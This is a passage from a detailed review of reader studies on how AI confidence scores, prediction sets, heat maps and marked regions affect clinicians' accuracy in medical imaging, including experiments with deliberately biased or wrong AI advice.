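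The last figure means that about a third of the women cleared by unaided readers had cancer, so the test set must have contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The readers may therefore have called more mammograms suspicious without getting better at telling cancers from healthy breasts, or the study may have been too small to detect an improvement. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies.

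### A knee X-ray score that was not a chance of being right

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, displayed a confidence score that readers could easily misunderstand. If p is the AI's probability of knee osteoarthritis, the score was |2p − 1|, or twice the distance of p from 50%. A probability of 50% gave a score of 0%, 70% gave 40%, and 95% gave 90%. Someone who sees "40% confident" may conclude that the AI is probably wrong, but if p is calibrated, the AI is right in 70% of such cases. Baltay and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test how participants understood the score.

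Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students without medical training judged 50 knee X-rays with and without AI, in sessions 28 days apart and in randomised order. In the AI session they answered first, then saw the AI's answer, its score and a heat map, and could revise their answer. The score always appeared with the AI's answer, so its separate effect can't be determined from this study.

Baltay and colleagues scored the answers twice, first against the labels in the images' public database and then against the judgments of a panel of one radiologist and two residents. The panel found 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to classify, which left 27. The published counts also allow estimates of adoption and resistance, assuming that every changed answer moved towards the AI's.

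| | Database labels, 50 images | Panel, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected after seeing the AI | 184 | 61 |
| Correct answers abandoned after seeing the AI | 59 | 40 |
| Adoption of correct advice (estimate) | 27% | 28% |
| Resistance to wrong advice (estimate) | 86% | 83% |
| Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | 4.9 | 1.5 |

Both rates are close to the 25% and 87% estimated for Chen and colleagues' radiologists, who saw no confidence score. The rates are similar whether answers are marked against the database labels or the panel's, but the gain in accuracy depends on which labels are used. The AI was right and the student wrong in 26% of judgements by the database labels, and in 16% by the panel's labels. Much of the apparent benefit came from the ambiguous images, on which the AI's advice moved students towards the database's answer. The panel's labels are not clearly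 more reliable than the database's, since its members often disagreed, so the AI's true benefit in this study is uncertain.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

A display could also tell clinicians how often the AI has been right before. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang et al. (2026) report that, among 272 participants, stating an AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but giving information about its performance on similar past cases did. They recommend designs for clinical software based on this result.

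The 272 participants were not clinicians. The sample and design match those of an experiment that Wang had already reported with Behzad, Gurney and colleagues in *Beyond Predictions* (2025). The team recruited US adults online and asked them to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000 from details such as age, education and working hours. Each participant judged 40 people and learned after each answer whether it was right. The AI judged 32 of the 40 correctly.

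One group worked without AI and was right 78.0% of the time. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with one kind of added information. One of these groups was shown the AI's accuracy on similar people. A second model had divided the population into subgroups by where the AI tended to make mistakes, and the display gave the AI's success rate in the relevant subgroup. The odds in the table are relative to the group that saw the answer alone.

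| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Odds of following the AI when it was right | Odds when it was wrong but its figure was high | Odds when it was wrong and its figure was low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Confidence in this answer | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

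Seeing the overall accuracy figure made people follow the AI somewhat more often but did not help them judge when to follow it. Participants who saw either of the two figures that varied from case to case followed correct answers more often, and followed wrong answers less often when the figure was suitably low. Both groups scored significantly higher than people without AI, and also above the AI's own 80%.

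But the experiment doesn't support the preference for accuracy on similar cases over a confidence score, which did at least as well. The article's abstract says that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Yet in those cases, people shown this information followed the AI more often than people shown only its answer. They followed it less often than people shown the confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

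The result also depended on how often the displayed figures were misleading. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a high figure. With more such errors, the same displays could have lowered accuracy.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports another experiment on lay people, who solved visual puzzles with an AI. Those who saw its probabilities agreed with 75.8% of its correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of its wrong ones. Those who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with more of the correct answers (84.2%) but recovered from fewer of the wrong ones (16.2%). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats.

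Even an accurate low-confidence warning is useful only if the person can do better than the AI in the cases where its confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which displaying confidence did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with those cases. But in the skin-cancer experiment in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), most participants correctly diagnosed two of the three cases the AI got wrong, even though the AI got 12 of 15 cases right and participants alone averaged only 53%. Showing low confidence on those two cases could have prompted participants to keep their own answer.

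### Prediction sets

A prediction set expresses uncertainty as a list of possible diagnoses, which is longer when the AI's prediction is less certain. The usual method is conformal prediction. For example, designers could use it to turn an AI's probabilities for pneumonia, lung cancer and heart failure into a list meant to include the true diagnosis for 90% of patients.

1. They collect a calibration sample of 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whose X-rays the AI did not see in training.
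2. They give each of these patients a score: 1 minus the probability that the AI gave to the true diagnosis. If the patient had cancer and the AI gave cancer 30%, the score is 0.70. High scores mean bad misses.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. (The general rule is to multiply the number of patients plus one by 0.9 and round up.) Here the cut-off is 0.80.
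4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than 0.80, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

If the AI gives a patient a 62% probability of pneumonia, 27% of cancer and 11% of heart failure, the prediction set is "pneumonia or cancer". If it gives pneumonia 90%, the set contains only pneumonia. The method works even if the AI's probabilities are miscalibrated, because the cut-off is based on how the AI actually performed on a calibration sample. It requires new patients to resemble that sample.

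The 90% is an average over all patients, and a clinician may wrongly apply it to an individual patient's set. A set that lists all three diagnoses always includes the correct one. If the overall rate is exactly 90% and some patients get the full set, the shorter sets must include the correct diagnosis less than 90% of the time. The rate may also fall below 90% for an uncommon disease. If 5% of patients have cancer, the software could leave cancer out of every set and still reach 90% overall by including the correct diagnosis for 95% of everyone else. Designers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each disease, but this makes the sets longer.

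Two large online experiments tested such sets on members of the public, not clinicians. Cresswell and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that included the true answer equally often. This suggests that the varying length was useful. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared the sets with the AI's top answer alone. For easy images, people did no better with the sets and sometimes did worse. The sets, especially short ones, had some advantage for images unlike those in the AI's training data.

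These averages don't measure the risk that a clinician who correctly suspects cancer will drop the diagnosis because the list omits it and she believes the software has ruled it out.

### Language models that are confidently wrong

General-purpose language models can now read medical images, and many clinicians and patients will see a model's certainty as a number or phrase in its answer. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) describes how certainty can also be measured from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked several times. The stated number is the easiest to obtain and read, but it is poorly calibrated without further training.

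Senoglu and colleagues tested MedGemma, a small medical model, on three sets of questions about images. On the hardest set, it answered 23.8% of questions correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 66 percentage points. If nearly all of that gap was overconfidence, its stated confidence was typically about 90%. Its confidence was also no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones (AUC 0.49, where guessing scores 0.5).

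Retraining cut the average gap to 18 points but raised the AUC only to 0.51. The model's stated confidence was lower overall, but a clinician still could not have used it to tell which answers were correct. On the easiest set, retraining raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.93, so stated confidence can become informative when the model has enough relevant knowledge.

Larger models are more accurate but still overconfident. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a test of difficult cases from Ashoka University in India. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro was 51% accurate on the first version, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists (*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

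RadLE 2.0 (2026) scores models on their confidence as well as their diagnoses. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models diagnosed 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed more cases correctly than any other model but scored lower than Claude Fable 5. Several leading models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and some models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

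RadLE 2.0 did not test clinicians using the models' answers, but they could respond as people did in the income experiment, where a high confidence figure nearly tripled the odds of following a wrong answer. Telling clinicians to trust the figure could make this worse. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites evidence from Rechkemmer and Yin that people's acceptance of an AI's answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on its stated confidence. As with exaggerated probabilities, repeated failures at "4 out of 4" could therefore lead clinicians to discount accurate figures, even a calibrated 90% from other software that uses the same word for it.

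## Reader studies of heat maps and marked regions

Unlike a confidence figure, a heat map points a clinician to a part of the image she can check, so she may be able to tell whether the AI responded to a hazy patch in the lung or to something irrelevant. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) is a common way to make heat maps. In the systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, seven of 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer used Grad-CAM, more than used any other image-based technique.

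### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which search an image for visual features layer by layer. The last of these layers produces a stack of feature maps. Each one is a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells, with high values where the network has detected one particular feature. To explain a diagnosis of pneumonia, the software does the following:

1. It takes the network's raw score for pneumonia, before the conversion to a probability.
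2. For every cell of every feature map, it calculates a gradient, which is how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over each feature map. This average is the map's weight. It is positive if the feature counts towards pneumonia and negative if it counts against.
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero.
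5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, with red for the highest values.

If y is the pneumonia score, A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), and n is the number of cells, steps 3 and 4 are:

**w_k = (1/n) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)**, summed over all cells

**heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ w_k × A_k(i, j))**, summed over all feature maps

Suppose there are only two feature maps. One responds to hazy texture and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to a sharp heart border and has a weight of −0.2. In the lower right lung their values are 3 and 1, so the heat there is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Over the heart their values are 0 and 4, which gives −0.8, and the software replaces this with zero. The heat therefore appears only over the lung. It looks blurred because each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide.

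### What a heat map doesn't show

A heat map shows which area of an image influenced the network's diagnosis, but not why. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explain how this can mislead. Suppose an AI diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of a mole. If the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the AI used it. But the AI may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area, because networks can learn to associate these with melanoma.

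Grad-CAM can also make a map for any diagnosis on the AI's list. For the man with the hazy patch, the maps for pneumonia and lung cancer might both highlight the lower right lung, because both diagnoses depend on the same patch. If he has cancer and the AI's answer is pneumonia, the map will look as sensible as it would for a correct answer.

The heat map also does not show how sure the AI is. Software often scales the colours so that the highest value in each image is red. A map for a pneumonia probability of 51% may therefore look as bright as one for 99%.

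### Tests of whether the highlighted area is the right one

Researchers can test a heat map by comparing it with the regions clinicians mark. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues did this with two networks that distinguish melanomas from moles. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other with dermatologists' notes on which features were present in each image. The networks were about equally accurate (80% and 81%), but their heat maps differed. Overlap with the clinicians' regions, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match), was 0.39 for the ordinary network and 0.48 for the other. On average, the ordinary network's map was about 4 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with about 36 times for the other. An accurate diagnosis therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI relied on the parts of the image a dermatologist would use.

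A different test scrambles the highlighted pixels and measures how much the AI's score changes. This shows whether the map is faithful, meaning that it marks what the network used, whether or not that makes medical sense. For example, a faithful map could show that the network relied on a pen mark, which would help a dermatologist spot the mistake. A map that always covers the middle of the mole may overlap well with the regions clinicians mark without showing what drove the output.

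The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports on a 2026 test at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad. Researchers compared heat maps from four vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, with regions that radiologists had identified on chest X-rays. The models located disease less well when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the study's principal investigator, said the models may diagnose first and then use that diagnosis to place the heat map. Such a map would be poor evidence for the diagnosis, because it would mark where that disease usually appears.

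The test also included two radiologists. They preferred MedGemma's maps even though those from another model, MAIRA-2, overlapped better with the marked regions, so overlap scores can't replace reader studies. The researchers suggest that a broader map may be more useful because a radiologist also examines the area around an abnormality.

### Melanoma with and without an explanation

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues tested their explained AI on 116 clinicians, who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or moles. Each clinician diagnosed about 15 images without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation was more specific than an ordinary heat map because it named and outlined the features the AI had detected, such as grey patterns or white lines. The last phase was also the first to show the AI's confidence.

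| | No AI | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI, all images | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding an explanation raised it by less than 1 point more, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). But compared with the diagnosis alone, the explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their own answers by 12% and their trust in the AI's answers by 18%. Their trust was almost the same whether the AI was confident (6.95) or unsure (6.96).

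Clinicians followed the AI slightly more often with the explanation. If the AI was right on about 81% of the images, as in its own test, agreement with correct output rose from roughly 80% to 82%. Agreement with wrong output rose by 5 points, but this was not statistically significant. These results give no evidence that the explanation helped clinicians tell correct output from wrong. The agreement with wrong output also overstates harmful deference, because a clinician may make the same mistake as the AI without its influence.

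Because the phases came in a fixed order, the clinicians had already seen the lesions twice by the last phase, which could have raised their confidence and accuracy without any explanation. This makes it harder to attribute the large gain in confidence to the explanation. It also strengthens the evidence that the explanation did little for accuracy, which rose only slightly even with the repeated viewing.

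A later experiment found a larger benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explained AI than with plain AI, this time a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). Over 16 images, that is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

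In the eye-tracking data, dermatologists made more fixations, or pauses of the gaze, when they disagreed with the AI and when lesions were complex. The researchers interpret this as greater mental effort. It suggests that the dermatologists didn't simply accept the AI's answer, although they may also disagree more often on lesions that take longer to examine anyway.

The two experiments gave different results on who benefits from explanations. In one, from 2024, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from the explanation (a correlation of 0.2), and accuracy fell most in a group who rarely practised it. The 2024 preprint of the eye-tracking study reports no such relationship (a correlation of −0.08). Because the first correlation was weak and did not appear in the second study, it is not a sound basis for deciding which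 clinicians should see explanations.

### Readers randomly assigned to a heat map

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided order effects by randomly assigning each participant to one kind of display. One group saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, another saw these with a Grad-CAM map, and others saw similar images or a written explanation. The researchers chose the images to set how often the AI was right, but they did not alter its output.

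In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or moles. The AI was right on 10 of the 12.

| Change in accuracy with AI, in percentage points | Diagnosis and confidence | The same with a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| All images | +4.8 | +5.5 |
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 |

Adding the heat map barely changed how much people gained from correct output or lost from wrong output. Nearly all of both effects came from the diagnosis and its confidence.

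In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed in their own diagnoses for a wider range of skin diseases. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. AI raised that by 21.5 percentage points on average, and by 25.8 points for physicians who saw no explanation. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but the differences in accuracy between displays were not statistically significant.

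Wrong AI output hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, but the experiment is a weak test of that resilience. Without the AI, the physicians were right in about one case in nine, so they had few correct answers to lose.

### Heat maps for diabetic eye disease

Sayres and colleagues (2019) tested heat maps on ophthalmologists grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes. They made the maps with integrated gradients, a method that measures the importance of each pixel by calculating gradients for a series of images between an empty one and the original (*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques for Visualizing Deep Learning*). The resulting maps have finer detail than Grad-CAM maps.

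*Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review, reports that the ophthalmologists graded more accurately with the AI's help than without it. They were slower at first but became faster with practice. Their confidence also rose, especially when they saw both the AI's grades and the heat maps. The review adds that they did better than "with the model predictions alone". This phrase could refer to ophthalmologists who saw only the grades or to the AI working alone, and only the first comparison would show that the heat maps helped.

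Accuracy fell for patients without retinopathy, possibly because a heat map can have bright areas even when the retina is healthy, and readers may mistake these for signs of disease. A gain in average accuracy would then hide extra false alarms among healthy patients.

### Marked regions on brain scans and X-rays

Unlike a heat map, which shows the pixels that influenced the AI's output, a mark around a suspected abnormality shows where the AI locates the disease. The reader can look inside the mark and judge whether the abnormality is there.

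*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of such marks published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The trial's design and sample match those in an earlier preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised readers, including other physicians and trainees, looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions, in randomised order: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with both its answer and marks on the scan. The AI's advice was correct for 80% of the cases. Yesil does not say whether the AI made the errors itself or the researchers planted them.

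When the advice was correct, readers' odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with the marked advice as without AI. A reader who is right 80% of the time alone would then be right 88% of the time. But this comparison combines the effect of the AI's answer with that of the marks. Yesil also reports that readers rated the marked answer as slightly more useful than the unmarked one. Reading time was less than two seconds shorter than without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

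Gaube and colleagues provide better evidence for the marks. They found that marks reduced under-reliance, meaning that readers less often ended with a diagnosis that conflicted with correct advice. Readers can under-rely only on advice they have seen, so the comparison must be with the AI's answer shown without marks. The marks helped most with difficult scans that did show bleeding. A small bleed may be visible on only a few of the many slices in a CT scan, and a mark directs the reader to it, so she can see it for herself and doesn't have to trust the AI's answer. Marks don't offer this benefit on a photograph of a mole, because the lesion is already in the middle of the picture.

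Marking a suspicious region doesn't always change a clinician's diagnosis, however. In Chen and colleagues' study, radiologists saw an outline around each suspected prostate tumour but changed their diagnosis in only a fifth of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. A radiologist who has found a suspicious area on a prostate MRI still has to judge whether it is cancer.

Gaube and colleagues also conclude that under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) did more harm than over-reliance (accepting wrong advice). This result depends partly on the AI's accuracy, which was 80%. Each reader saw correct advice on 40 scans and wrong advice on 10, and so had four times as many chances to under-rely as to over-rely. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance might do more harm.

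*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that marks on chest X-rays helped when the advice was correct, improving the performance of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7% (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. These results cover correct advice only, so they don't show whether marks also make physicians more likely to follow wrong advice.

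### Confidence that rises without accuracy

Several experiments found that explanations raised people's confidence more clearly than their accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes an experiment that separates the two effects especially well. Its 27 participants solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw a heat map or a written explanation. They could revise their answers at each step.

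| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports a study of ten sonographers who estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The AI's estimates cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations based on typical example images raised their confidence but did not significantly reduce the error further. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, physicians' confidence rose significantly with a heat map, by about 3%, but not with the diagnosis alone. This doesn't establish that the heat map raised confidence more than the diagnosis alone, because a significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in another may differ only by chance.

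The extra confidence may be useful reassurance. The puzzle solvers became much more accurate after seeing the AI's answer but no more confident, so the later rise in confidence could be a delayed response to a real improvement. Confidence can also matter when the diagnosis stays the same. In an invented example, a dermatologist judges 100 lesions to be harmless moles, and 95 of them are. She removes any lesion unless she is at least 90% sure it is harmless, and she is only 85% sure of each, so all 100 patients have surgery. If an explanation raised her confidence to 92% for only the 95 harmless moles, 95 people would avoid an operation, but a reader study that scored only her diagnoses would show no change.

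The explanation might instead raise her confidence to 92% for all 100 lesions. Her accuracy would again stay the same, and her average confidence would be closer to her true success rate of 95%. Yet five patients would keep a melanoma that she would otherwise have removed. The extra confidence is useful only if it rises more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

The available evidence gives little sign that the confidence clinicians gain from heat maps is warranted. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians' confidence rose by about the same amount when the AI's confidence was high (0.28 points) as when it was low (0.22 points), and they trusted its high-confidence answers no more than the others. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy less well with the non-written explanations, which included heat maps. Neither result is decisive,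 since the melanoma study used a fixed order and Xu's physicians were seldom right when working alone. But a hospital that adopted heat maps because clinicians felt surer with them would be assuming that the added confidence was warranted, which no study here has shown.

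## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI output

A good AI is rarely wrong, so researchers get few chances to measure whether a display makes clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. Suppose an AI gets 5 of 100 X-rays wrong, and a radiologist working alone would get 3 of those 5 right. Each radiologist then provides only three chances to see whether she resists wrong advice. If radiologists resist wrong advice about 70% of the time, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points would take roughly 320 chances, and so more than 100 radiologists. If the researchers replaced the AI's output with a wrong answer on 20 of the images, and each radiologist would get 14 of those right alone, they would need only about 23 radiologists.

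Researchers often plant errors in the AI's output. Some instead use an AI that makes many mistakes on its own. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 11 of 22 physicians diagnosed 16 written cases with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each, and in 8 cases the list did not include the correct one. But physicians may treat an AI that fails half the time quite differently from one that is right 95% of the time.

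Wrong output can do substantial harm. Alberdi and colleagues ran a 2004 experiment, cited in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. When the software had missed a cancer, 21% of readers who saw its output reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers who worked without it.

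### What planting errors changes

The researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, from 13% of cases to half in the experiments described here. Average accuracy over all cases is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital where the AI errs less often.

Planted errors may also differ from those an AI system usually makes. They can occur on easy images and come with high confidence, as with the falsified class probabilities in dermatology. Clinicians might reject such an error because it is absurd, or accept it because there is no low confidence score to warn them, so an experiment could underestimate or overestimate how often they follow wrong output.

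Radiologists may also suspect that the experimenters are testing whether they defer to the AI, in which case they will probably check its answers more carefully than they would at work. Researchers use cover stories to prevent this, but the stories don't always work. One of the six radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study didn't fully believe the cover story, and the researchers left that radiologist out of the analysis.

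### A biased AI for patients with breathing failure

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the largest of these experiments, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They tested whether clinicians would stop relying on a faulty AI if they could see what it based its output on. The FDA had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

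The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause. The Hospitalist reports that the first two descriptions came without AI, the next six with AI scores for the three diseases, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each AI score and 231 to see the score alone.

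For three of the six patients, the scores came from a standard AI. For the other three, one of the scores came from a biased AI. The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three versions of the bias, and each clinician met only one:

- Pneumonia was always highly likely if the patient was 80 or older.
- Heart failure was always highly likely if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
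- Chronic obstructive lung disease was always highly likely if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

To produce the bias against older patients, the researchers trained an AI to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. The heat maps accurately showed what the AI relied on, highlighting signs of age such as low bone density, outside the lungs, where nobody would look for pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the problem obvious.

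| | Score alone | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Change with the standard AI, in percentage points | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Change with the biased AI, in percentage points | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard AI raised it, and the heat maps hardly reduced the loss. Gotkine (2023) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* that the difference of 2.3 points (before rounding) between the groups with and without heat maps was not statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, the maps recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Most of the loss came from a fall in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear of it. The design made this likely, since all three biases produce false alarms rather than missed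 diseases. The trial therefore can't show whether a heat map would help a clinician notice a disease that an AI has missed.

Clinicians were assigned to the two groups at random, so the comparison between the groups is sound. The comparison with unaided accuracy is weaker because each clinician assessed only two patients without AI, and always before the patients with AI.

Based on the published figures, showing the score alone would lower average accuracy if more than about one patient in five received biased output. With heat maps, the threshold would be about one in three. This is the most favourable estimate for heat maps, because it treats as real a difference that may be due to chance.

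The trial doesn't establish why clinicians didn't use the warning. Some may not have looked at the maps or known what the colours meant. Others may have seen the highlighted bones but assumed the map was imprecise. The participants decide on treatment and don't normally specialise in reading images, and the researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might understand the explanations better. The researchers concluded that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI".

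### Boxes compared with typical examples

A second experiment compared two kinds of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. The participants were 220 US physicians, 132 in radiology and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents, who are still in specialist training. Each participant read eight X-rays, looking at each image before seeing the advice. They were told the advice came from an AI about as good as experts, but radiologists had written it. The advice was correct for six cases and wrong for two, which were chosen at random.

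One randomised group saw a box around the region of the image that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The researchers call this a local explanation because it concerns the individual image. The other group saw a global explanation, which describes how the AI works in general. This was a typical X-ray of the proposed disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it. Physicians could accept, change or reject the advice.

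| | Box around the region | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% of 583 readings | 85.3% of 723 readings |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% of 191 readings | 26.1% of 238 readings |
| Time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were clearly more accurate than those who saw examples. The gain was largest for findings that are easy to overlook. For a broken rib, accuracy was 64% with a box and 46% with an example, probably because a typical picture of a broken rib doesn't show which of the patient's ribs to inspect.

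Physicians given wrong advice were right about a quarter of the time in both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Accuracy was higher with boxes on four of the eight X-rays and lower on the other four. The published standard errors, about 1 percentage point, make the comparison between groups look more precise than it is. They match what one gets by using all 1,735 readings in the study for every figure, but would be about 3 points if based only on the readings with wrong advice. Boxes could therefore have reduced accuracy by 10 points or more, or raised it by several, without the experiment detecting it.

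The physicians gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, so it is impossible to tell how many of their wrong answers they would have given without it. No group saw the advice without an explanation.

### Quick agreement and stated confidence in the box experiment

The researchers also devised a measure called simple trust. It is the agreement between the physician's final diagnosis and the advice, divided by the seconds the physician spent considering the advice. Quick agreement gives a strongly positive score, and quick disagreement gives a strongly negative one. Scores were higher with boxes than with examples, whether the advice was correct or wrong. The researchers describe simple trust as reliance without verification, and warn that boxes may make physicians accept wrong advice too readily.

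The measure doesn't fully support that interpretation, because it also depends on speed. A physician who agrees completely with the advice scores 4% per second if she takes 25 seconds and 5% if she takes 20. Boxes saved about four seconds per case, so some of the higher score may only reflect speed. Physicians may have been faster because a box is quicker to verify than a comparison with another patient's X-ray. The accuracy figures are more direct evidence of harm from wrong advice, but they don't settle the question.

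Each piece of advice also came with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, boxes improved accuracy among physicians who weren't radiologists only if the stated confidence was 80% or more, and among radiologists only if it was below 80%. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were especially swayed by high-confidence advice with a box, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of low-confidence advice with only an example.

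This result is hard to interpret because the explanations changed along with the number. High-confidence boxes fitted the abnormality more tightly, and high-confidence examples were more typical of the disease, so physicians may have responded to those differences rather than to the percentage. The researchers also assigned the confidence at random, so advice marked 90% was wrong as often as advice marked 65%. Physicians therefore lost no accuracy by ignoring the number, and the experiment can't show how they would treat an informative one.

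Neither the type of explanation nor the stated confidence significantly affected how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnosis. Asking them which display they preferred would not have revealed the 7.5-point difference in accuracy.

### Advice with and without arrows

Susanne Gaube and colleagues ran two experiments with similar chest X-rays, but only the first included some wrong advice. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiment, in which physicians received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. The researchers did not mark the images. Physicians were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, an article on the same experiment, concludes that physicians did not effectively filter out the inaccurate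 advice.

Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but this didn't stop them from following it. The content of the advice therefore seems to have mattered more than its source, and the harm from wrong advice may not be specific to AI.
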